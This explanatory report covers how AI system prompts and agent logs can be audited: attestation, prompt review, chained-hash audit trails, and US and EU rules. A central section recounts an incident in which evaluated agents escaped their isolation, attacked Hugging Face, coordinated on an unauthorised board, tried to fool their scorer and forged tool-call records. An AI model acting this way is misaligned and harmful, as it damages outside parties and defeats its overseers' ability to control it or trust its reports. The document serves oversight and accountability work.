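Attestation relies on the hardware working as its manufacturer promises and, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, on an up-to-date list of approved software. Somebody also has to inspect the program because, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) emphasises, attestation proves which code ran, not that the code is harmless. A program could hash the disclosed prompt, add Grok's 11 old instructions and then run the model, and the signature would still be valid. H(π) would also be correct if other software added the instructions to a user's post before it reached the secure hardware. The user would notice only by comparing H(x) with the hash of what she had written.

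A mathematical proof can replace the hardware's signature. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the provider publishes commitments, which are values that bind it to particular weights and a particular configuration without revealing them. To change a hidden prompt, it has to publish a new commitment to the configuration. Outsiders could then see when the configuration changed, but they couldn't be sure that the prompt had, because replacing a key used for random sampling also requires a new commitment.

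### Confidential review

Outsiders who aren't allowed to read a prompt could rely on an independent auditor who has read it. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that developers submit system prompts to such auditors before release, with the text kept confidential. Prompts that meet a common standard would receive a public certificate, and developers whose prompts fail would get a report on what to fix.

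AISPA stands for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance. Its auditors divide a prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and label the relevant ones as protective or problematic for users under eight criteria. They leave out instructions that only define what the product does. The examples below are shortened from real prompts:

| Criterion | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
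|---|---|---|
| Identity | Say that you are not a person | Never say that you are an AI model |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip a faulty trigger and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users when others will see their data | Use personal data in answers without explanation |
| Safe actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command shows no output, assume it worked |
| User's control | Do only what the user asked | Change the subject without the user asking |
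| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Add no content policies of your own |
| Preventing harm | Respond to signs of distress first | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness | Adapt your tone, but stay polite and neutral | Consider yourself uncensored, even if offensive |

The researchers tried the criteria on prompts from 88 products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts labeled an instruction "problematic" only if all three agreed, so the count of such instructions is probably conservative.

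The paper's final data has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. These cover 1,818 passages, some with several labels, although the abstract gives a figure of 3,249 instructions. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them under all eight criteria, and 34 had at least one problematic instruction. Problematic instructions were most common under the user control criterion, where they affected 18.2% of products. Many of these were agents and coding assistants whose prompts included instructions to carry out a plan without asking the user first.

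From 2024 to late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones, while Venice, at the other extreme, averaged 2.0 protective and 3.0 problematic. Protective labels are a poor measure of safety because a longer prompt has more room for them and a well-trained model may not need them. Problematic instructions are more informative because each one is a specific sentence that a developer can defend or remove.

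The study tested the criteria but not the confidential process, because its prompts came from public collections of leaked and disclosed texts. To check authenticity, Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in another collection and found one for 50 products. Their description of the overlap as high overstates it, since only 22 pairs overlapped by more than 70%, and only 12 by more than 90%.

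Low overlap between two copies of a prompt doesn't mean that either is fake, because one may be incomplete. One copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters, while another, which included the full tool descriptions, had 237,000. The overlap measure divides twice the length of the matching text by the combined length of both copies, so even if the longer copy contained every word of the shorter one, the overlap would be only about 60%.

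A developer that submitted its own prompt would avoid some of these problems, but it could submit one text and deploy another. Attestation could help users detect this. The auditor would publish the hash of the approved prompt, and users could check for the same hash in the signature on each answer without seeing the prompt itself. Frequent changes would still be a problem, since each one would need a new review. This would have applied, for example, to each of xAI's edits to Grok's prompts in July 2025.

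### An authentic prompt can still do harm

None of these checks proves that a prompt's effect is acceptable. If xAI had published all 11 old instructions the moment they went live, and secure hardware had signed them with every reply, the bot would still have praised Hitler. Yet the disclosure would have been authentic, complete, current and dated, and a statistical test would have found no mismatch.

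A reviewer using AISPA would probably have objected to the line about offending people, which resembles the problematic example for fairness. The line about reflecting the tone of a post is harder to judge, because the protective example under the same criterion also tells the model to adapt its tone. The Grok line lacked that example's safeguard, "while staying polite and neutral", but a reviewer could easily have passed the line as a matter of style.

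Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One guardrail in their tests recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a signature showing that it had run would be just as valid for the 46% it missed.

Judging a prompt's effect requires running the system on difficult inputs. xAI's statement says the company normally tests the bot's prompt and model together before release, but the July update still reached users. After removing the old instructions, xAI simulated the threads that had set off the posts. The statement says these simulations confirmed the repair, but gives no figures that an outsider could check.

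## What can stored prompts establish after an incident?

To check a claim like xAI's that its repair worked, an engineer needs records from the time of the fault. She can't use today's prompt to work out what a model received last March, because the template, the search collection and the customer's order may all have changed since. She has to rely on the trace, which contains only what the company chose to store before anyone complained.

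### What a trace has to contain

For the tent complaint, a useful trace would hold the following:

| Item | What the engineer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full input | The bot received the old returns page with its 60-day rule |
| Versions of the model and prompt template | Whether another chat ran on the same system |
| Settings, such as temperature and effort | Whether a replay would be a fair comparison |
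| Tool calls and results | The order database returned a purchase made 45 days earlier |
| Output, before and after any filter | The model itself produced "60 days" |
| Time of each step, with a time zone | The chat took place after the shop changed its rule |
| Who approved each change, and why | Who allowed the search to return pages of any age |

Companies most often lack the last item. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that engineers' tools track technical details but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. It gives the invented example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, when the evidence is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads.

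One proposal is to record human decisions and technical events in a single log. An approval might authorise a new prompt, a waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation states, for example, that the company holds a licence for its data. Each decision is recorded with the person responsible, the reason, and the model or deployment it applies to. Technical events, such as a changed setting, have the same basic fields, so an auditor can filter the log by deployment and see whether a prompt went live before or after somebody approved it.

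Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design works in ordinary software. They do not report trying it with auditors or in a company, and list such studies as future work. The part of the library that monitors a live service stores very little text. It records a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. In the tent case, the engineer could use such a log to prove that a saved copy of the input was genuine, but if nobody had saved a copy, the engineer could not recover the 60-day sentence from the hash.

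OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools use to record what software does, has a similar default. The versions of its generative AI conventions published in 2025 leave out system instructions, messages and outputs unless the developer turns on their collection. A developer who does so can put the text in the trace or store it elsewhere and record a reference to it. A software firm that installed such a tool and kept the default settings might learn that the tent chat had an input of 2,641 tokens, but could not read the text.

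### How chained hashes reveal editing

A company under investigation has a motive to alter its log. Ojewale and colleagues make alterations detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

`h_i = SHA-256(entry_i, h_(i−1))`

Here is a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones have 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
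|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 January: manager approves the search settings | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 14 March: bot tells customer "60 days" | 3fa1 | b72c |
| 3 | 16 March: engineer removes the old returns page | b72c | 90de |

Suppose someone at the firm later changes "60 days" in entry 2 to "30 days". An auditor recalculates the entry's hash and gets 15e8, which doesn't match the recorded b72c. If they also replaced b72c with 15e8 in entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists b72c as the previous hash.

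If the culprit also recalculates entry 3, the log will have no mismatches. The auditor can detect this only if somebody outside the firm kept the original final hash, 90de. Ojewale and colleagues suggest depositing hashes with an outside timestamping service, but as an option. They say that replaying the chain confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong a claim without such a deposit. If the culprit deletes entry 3, for example, the first two entries still form a valid chain.

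Even with an outside copy of the final hash, an auditor can't use the chain to detect an entry that the software never wrote. If the logging program had been down on 14 March, the entries for the January approval and the repair would link directly to each other and pass every check. To notice the gap, the auditor would need a separate record, such as the customer's screenshot or the model provider's bill for that day. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. If the software had wrongly recorded "30 days" at the start, the hashes would still match.

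### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A complete trace also contains personal information about the customer. The tent chat includes her order and her contact preference, and other people tell chatbots about their health or debts. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to minimise personal content, prefer metadata to raw text, and record who reads the logs. These measures protect customers, but engineers can't examine deleted text when they debug a failure.

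Keeping evidence and protecting privacy conflict less for some parts of the input than for others. The faulty returns page and the system prompt contained no personal data, so the firm could keep both for years and delete the customer's messages much sooner. The purchase date is a harder case because it is personal, yet without it nobody can tell whether the bot's answer was wrong for this customer. The firm must decide how long to keep such details, within any limits the law sets. If it deletes them after 30 days, no evidence will be left for a customer who complains in the third month, but keeping five years of records would give a thief or a curious employee far more to read.

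If a chained log contains a customer's own words, erasing them looks the same as tampering. The firm can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a hash of it in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. But a hash of something short, such as a phone number, isn't private, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The usual fix is to add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and to delete that value together with the text.

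### Seventy thousand messages

The largest public test of stored records so far came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's account was 37 pages long. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, 26 August.

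The second report is more useful here because it explains in detail how the investigators used the records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission in a shared internal system, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

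The copy of the board came from a store with about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' usual way of starting a message, and a check of the rest found no sign of deliberate communication. Because the board limited the length of an entry, most of the 1.2 million were fragments of files. The investigators wrote search patterns to find fragments that belonged together and tried to decode them. This left about 6,000 files, 63,000 separate messages and some entries they couldn't classify. Together these make up the reported "over 70,000 messages and files" from about 1,200 agents.

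One person spending a minute on each of 70,000 items would need 1,167 hours, or about 29 forty-hour weeks. A minute is optimistic, because the messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without knowing what the sender was doing. The transcripts were far longer, though Wijk and colleagues say only that many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, and a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

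The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to the public, do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or trying to warn a human. The model explained each relevant passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. More copies of the model then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote reports. The investigators checked these reports against excerpts from the original transcripts. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free. The reports alone came to well over a thousand pages, too many to check thoroughly.

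### Checking that the records were complete

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took 15 messages about the attack from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for three messages, and OpenAI found it for six after a more thorough search. Using a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

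OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 transcripts from the period that mentioned the board's location. This time the investigators traced 100 random messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity. The first claim is slightly too strong if it rests on the sample alone, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share just under 95%.

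The first set could easily have misled the investigators. OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by a reasonable method, but about 70% of the activity was missing, and nothing in the transcripts would have shown this. The investigators found out by comparing them with a second record. Hugging Face's own forensics team produced a third by reconstructing about 17,600 actions from the company's logs.

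The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance when they asked the computer for the date. If an agent saw the clock at steps a and b, the estimated time of a step k between them is:

`t(k) = t(a) + (k − a) / (b − a) × [t(b) − t(a)]`

If an agent saw 14:00 at step 10 and 14:20 at step 30, step 15 would be estimated at 14:05. But if a single command at step 12 had taken 15 of those minutes, the true time would be about 14:16. To measure such errors, Wijk and colleagues hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These tests overrepresent stretches where the agent checked the clock often, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. A timestamp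 on every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

### What the investigators could establish

The original instructions did not ask for the attack. They told each agent to use one specified weakness in a test program and warned that any other approach would fail. But the designers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve that way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They then found the board, where other agents were making requests and assigning work.

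An auditor who had only the task prompt would have seen a clear prohibition but no explanation for what followed. The full input is more informative because one agent's message becomes part of another agent's prompt. In one exchange, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. The first agent then wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" in its reasoning. With both transcripts and the board, the investigators could trace the decision from the first agent's question to the other's reply and back to the first agent's reasoning.

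The records also changed the explanation of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers to their tasks, as one might have guessed. The analysis model examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for only about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so the order of the two motives is more believable than the exact numbers.

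Several agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the transcripts shows an agent warning a human.

### Gaps and false entries

Agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so many tried to alter them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary for Redwood, lists tampering with logs among the agents' projects. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the record of a tool call is false. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

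The investigators found only small, obvious trials like this one, and they can't rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to spot. Chained hashes would not have helped, because the output was already false when the software stored it. A useful defence would be to record tool calls from a place the agent can't reach and compare that record with the stored one.

Other evidence was lost. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent steps. Agents had also used an earlier board in June, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that held it, which erased the messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date. Some agents also communicated through other channels. Agents had gained administrator access to the later board's system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied that board, so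 they might have edited it, although the investigators think this unlikely.

The board was also weak evidence of who wrote what. Agents chose their own names, and only 19 identities had published a key for signing messages by the end of 13 July. Together they signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. The investigators had to match each of the others to the transcript of the agent that sent it.

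They could not explain why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. A log at OpenAI presumably records what ended those runs. They also report that OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments on 7 July, two days after it started a security investigation into the agents' earlier activity. The report doesn't name who approved the restart or on what conditions, and whether the safeguards were adequate was outside its scope. The log that Ojewale and colleagues propose would have a separate entry for that decision.

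OpenAI also allowed the investigators to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so many of the quotations in the report are paraphrases, and it could remove any information that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

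The investigation's scope also excluded the cause of the misbehaviour in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Can a model find the faulty step?

If people can't read the traces, much depends on how well models can. Models did poorly in early tests. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used 148 traces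 with 841 labelled errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the location and the type of each error.

Those models are far behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in late 2026. The Hugging Face investigation is newer evidence, although nobody had marked the right answers in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol did well at finding the action that wrote a given message. That task suits models because a model can search repeatedly and check each match against the exact text.

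The model was much less reliable when the task required judgement. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. One search estimated that 20% or more of agents were interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier versions with looser criteria gave about 50%. The first searches for deception missed the false tool calls, and a later search designed to find them still missed those made by the agent that had founded the board. The model also invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

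The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the model's write-up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught one. Adding a second model from a different company as a reader would reduce this risk, and comparing the two models' labels would show where people most need to check.

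Someone also has to read the record in time to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI plans to increase monitoring of its models' written reasoning, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### Reasoning as a record of text

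An agent's written reasoning is part of its output. It is a useful record of what the agent wrote before it acted, but it may not be a true account of why it acted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models of that time became more likely to choose A on new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

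The Hugging Face agents had less incentive than most agents to disguise their reasoning. One wrote that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged", and a search found no evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. That makes deliberate deception less likely, but an agent can still be wrong about why it acted. An agent that wrote that it joined the attack to help its peers might have joined anyway, because of habits acquired in training. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

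The direct test would be to replay an agent's input without the board's messages and see whether it still attacked. The investigators could not do this for the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* states that the company deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%, remained available, so OpenAI could still run the test on those agents' inputs.

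## What do laws and procurement rules require?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read OpenAI's records because the company invited them, and it set the terms. A government buyer, a regulator or a court can sometimes demand prompts or logs from an unwilling company, but few rules mention prompts. Neumann and colleagues looked for policy documents that treat system prompts as something to govern and found eight: three from the United Kingdom, two from the United States, and one each from the European Union, Australia and Singapore. Several are only guidance, such as the UK's Data and AI Ethics Framework, which tells public-sector teams to document their system prompts.

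California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, but the law does not list the system prompt among the report's required contents.

### What US agencies can ask vendors for

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

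System prompts are relevant to that last exception. The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". The "or" lets a vendor disclose something other than the prompt. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) overlooks this in saying that vendors "must disclose" these documents.

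OMB issued its guidance in December 2025. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency buying a language model must request four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

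The memo lists the system prompt separately, among items that an agency may request if its planned use calls for more information. The memo focuses mainly on instructions for how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An agency can also ask about system prompts that a vendor has added to another company's model. An agency that requests none of this can buy a chatbot without anyone in government having read the prompt.

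Agencies may not get everything they ask for. Many buy through resellers, and OMB acknowledges that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. If a government office bought the camping shop's bot, the software firm could hand over its own 420 tokens of instructions but perhaps not the provider's 180.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a standard clause that obliges contractors to provide, on request, "information sufficient to describe" system prompts that "materially affect model behavior". A contractor could apparently satisfy this with a summary. For example, "The prompt asks for short messages between tool calls" would fairly summarise the line that made Claude Code worse, but an engineer would need the exact wording to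 test its effect. The contractor also has to judge which prompts materially affect behaviour, and tests can miss an effect, as Anthropic's initially did with that line.

The same clause requires advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation. The list does not include changes to the system prompt, although some would count as changes to safety policy. More usefully for debugging, contractors must give the department a way to log and audit its interactions with the system, so it does not have to rely entirely on the vendor's records. The clause does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

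The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has proposed a clause that relies more on testing. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June 2026 version lists system prompts and retrieved documents as ways a contractor might introduce bias. The government could run automated tests without warning, using questions it had not shown the contractor, which would make it hard to pass by preparing a special prompt. However, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the documentation duties have an exception for trade secrets, which a contractor might use to withhold its prompt. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*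 (2026).

Vendors who break these terms can lose money. If an agency ends a contract for non-compliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the executive order makes the vendor pay to decommission its model. The Energy Department can also withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the contractor's performance history. A deliberate lie could cost a vendor more, because OMB tells agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

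An agency can use these powers only if it notices a problem. Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### System prompts in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The chapter that mentions system prompts applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". A company that signs it must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, a Model Report on each such model. Measure 7.1 requires the report to specify how the company intends the model to operate, including by stating the model's principles and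 how it should prioritise them, listing the topics it should refuse, and "providing the system prompt".

One model can have many system prompts, and the measure does not specify which to provide. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that a company must provide the prompts for all its own products that use the model, including its website, apps and API. The report is supposed to help the AI Office judge whether the company's precautions match the risks, and a single prompt could mislead the office. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a political question, but its API prompt did not.

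Chan's interpretation is not official, but it makes more sense than the alternative, which would let a company submit its most harmless prompt. He doubts that the Code covers prompts written by other firms that build on the model, since the provider can't foresee them. For the camping shop's bot, then, the AI Office might see the provider's instructions but not the software firm's.

The Code's glossary, which Chan quotes, defines a system prompt as text the model receives "before a user interaction begins". This definition seems to exclude text the software adds later, such as the prompts that keep Codex working towards a goal or the instructions hidden in WhatsApp's help pages.

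The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. The interim report need not contain the system prompt, so a model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the prompt.

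Independent evaluators who test a model for systemic risk also receive the system prompt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, and only when a summary is needed, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

Neumann and colleagues object that the Code does not require prompt versions, change logs or a new evaluation when a prompt changes. This is a little too harsh, because companies must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a version number, a date and a log of what changed in the report. They must also update it sooner if something seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. But most prompt edits would not do that, so a company could change its prompt many times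 between reports, and the 16 hours Grok spent running on discarded instructions could easily have gone unrecorded.

After a serious incident, Measure 9.2 of the Code also requires the company to report the root cause and describe what contributed to the model's outputs, "including the inputs used". Those inputs could include the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results. But the AI Act defines serious incidents as events such as deaths, major damage or breaches of fundamental rights, so a wrong refund answer would not count.

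Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Companies that haven't signed the Code must still comply with the Act, and Chan notes that the Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's.

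Chan suggests that the AI Office detect a false prompt by comparing it with versions that outsiders have extracted from the product. A mismatch would justify asking the company about it but would not prove that the company had lied, since extracted prompts are often incomplete.

### Must high-risk systems log their prompts?

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The provider (Article 19) and the organisation that uses the system (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

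None of these articles mentions prompts. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and those logs must include the input that led to a match. A company that sells a language model for screening job applications might therefore argue that it only needs to log times, model versions and errors. But such a log could not show that the prompt had told the model to mark down applicants over 50. A regulator could reasonably answer that the log fails to meet Article 12 because it cannot help anyone find this risk. The regulator's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the text does not settle the question.

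The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the duties apply, an applicant who complains in the eighth month may still find that the company has lawfully deleted the log. The camping shop's bot is not a high-risk system, so these articles would not require the shop to keep any logs.

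### What can a court order a company to produce?

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other if the request is proportionate to the case. These records can include prompts and chat logs, even though the rules were not written with them in mind.

In the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. Conversation logs record what users wrote and what the model answered, so anyone who wanted the hidden instructions would have to request those as well.

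Claiming that a prompt is confidential protects a company less in court than in procurement. A judge can restrict access to the lawyers and their experts, who can then examine the prompt without making it public. If a company loses electronic records that it had a duty to preserve, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. But lawsuits are too slow and expensive to be practical for a small purchase such as a tent.

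The table compares what each rule provides:

| Rule | Regulator or court | Buyer | Public | Consequence of a false or missing disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance | No access | System prompt, if the agency asks | No access | Termination and decommissioning costs |
| Energy Department clause | No access | Description of the system prompt, on request | No access | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
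| EU Code, Measure 7.1 | System prompt | No access | Summary of the report, where needed | Fines, if the company also breaks the AI Act |
| AI Act, high-risk logs | Logs, on request | Logs it controls | No access | Fines, once the duties apply |
| US lawsuits | Relevant records | The same, if it sues | Whatever enters the open court record | Court sanctions, up to losing the case |

These rules give the public almost no access to chatbot prompts, so anyone who wants to read one still depends on voluntary publication or leaks.

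### A false sense of control

A regulator who obtains a prompt still has to decide what it shows. Neumann and colleagues reviewed what researchers claim that system-level instructions can achieve. They started with 923 records from 2022 to 2025, removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, and screened the abstracts of 746. They then read 373 papers in full and kept the 287 that made a distinct claim. They sorted the claims into eight kinds of goal and marked whether each claim was favourable or critical. The first six goals below concern the behaviour of the system, and the last two concern the instructions themselves:

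| Goal | A favourable claim | A critical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than a user's own |
| Accessibility | People can change behaviour by editing text | People can read the text but still not predict its effect |
| Adaptability | A prompt can give a model a specialised role | The effect of a role may be largely random |
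| Performance | Well-designed instructions improve accuracy | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions keeps behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow lower-ranked instructions more reliably |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | A malicious system prompt can itself be an attack |
| Implementation | Automatic optimisation improves prompts | Optimised prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
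| Auditability | Good records let auditors trace a prompt's use | Frequent edits make it hard to tell which version was active |

Some of these disagreements may be less serious than they look. The review collected claims without weighing the evidence for each or examining how the claims changed over time. A 2023 paper and a 2025 paper can reach opposite conclusions because the later one tested a better model, and experiments do show large improvements in instruction following since 2023. Two claims that seem to conflict can also both be true if they concern different tasks.

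Still, the review gives policymakers good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its prompt. Neumann and colleagues warn that rules based on that inference can create a "false sense of control", in which officials believe they have dealt with a risk because the prompt contains a suitable sentence. A company could add "be neutral and nonpartisan" to its prompt, disclose the prompt and pass an inspection even if the model became no more neutral.

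Neumann and colleagues see a weakness in the American guidance. OMB lists system prompts among the documents to request but leaves them out of the part on model evaluations, so an agency could read a prompt without testing what it does. Agencies can separately request the results of bias tests, which would help, but the memo does not require anyone to run those tests with the disclosed prompt. The EU's Code does better because evaluators receive the prompt as part of their work, but Neumann and colleagues fault it for not addressing the layers of instructions that different companies add.

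### Why disclosure can still be useful

A prompt is evidence of intent even if the model does not always follow it. A regulator could ask Meta why someone wrote the instruction about data protection authorities for WhatsApp's support chatbot without first measuring how often the chatbot obeyed it.

Companies may also write fewer such instructions if they expect an official to read them. No study cited here measures this effect, and a company could avoid disclosing an instruction by putting it in a retrieved document or training the behaviour into the model. But both take more effort than adding a line to a prompt, and a court could demand the retrieved document as evidence.

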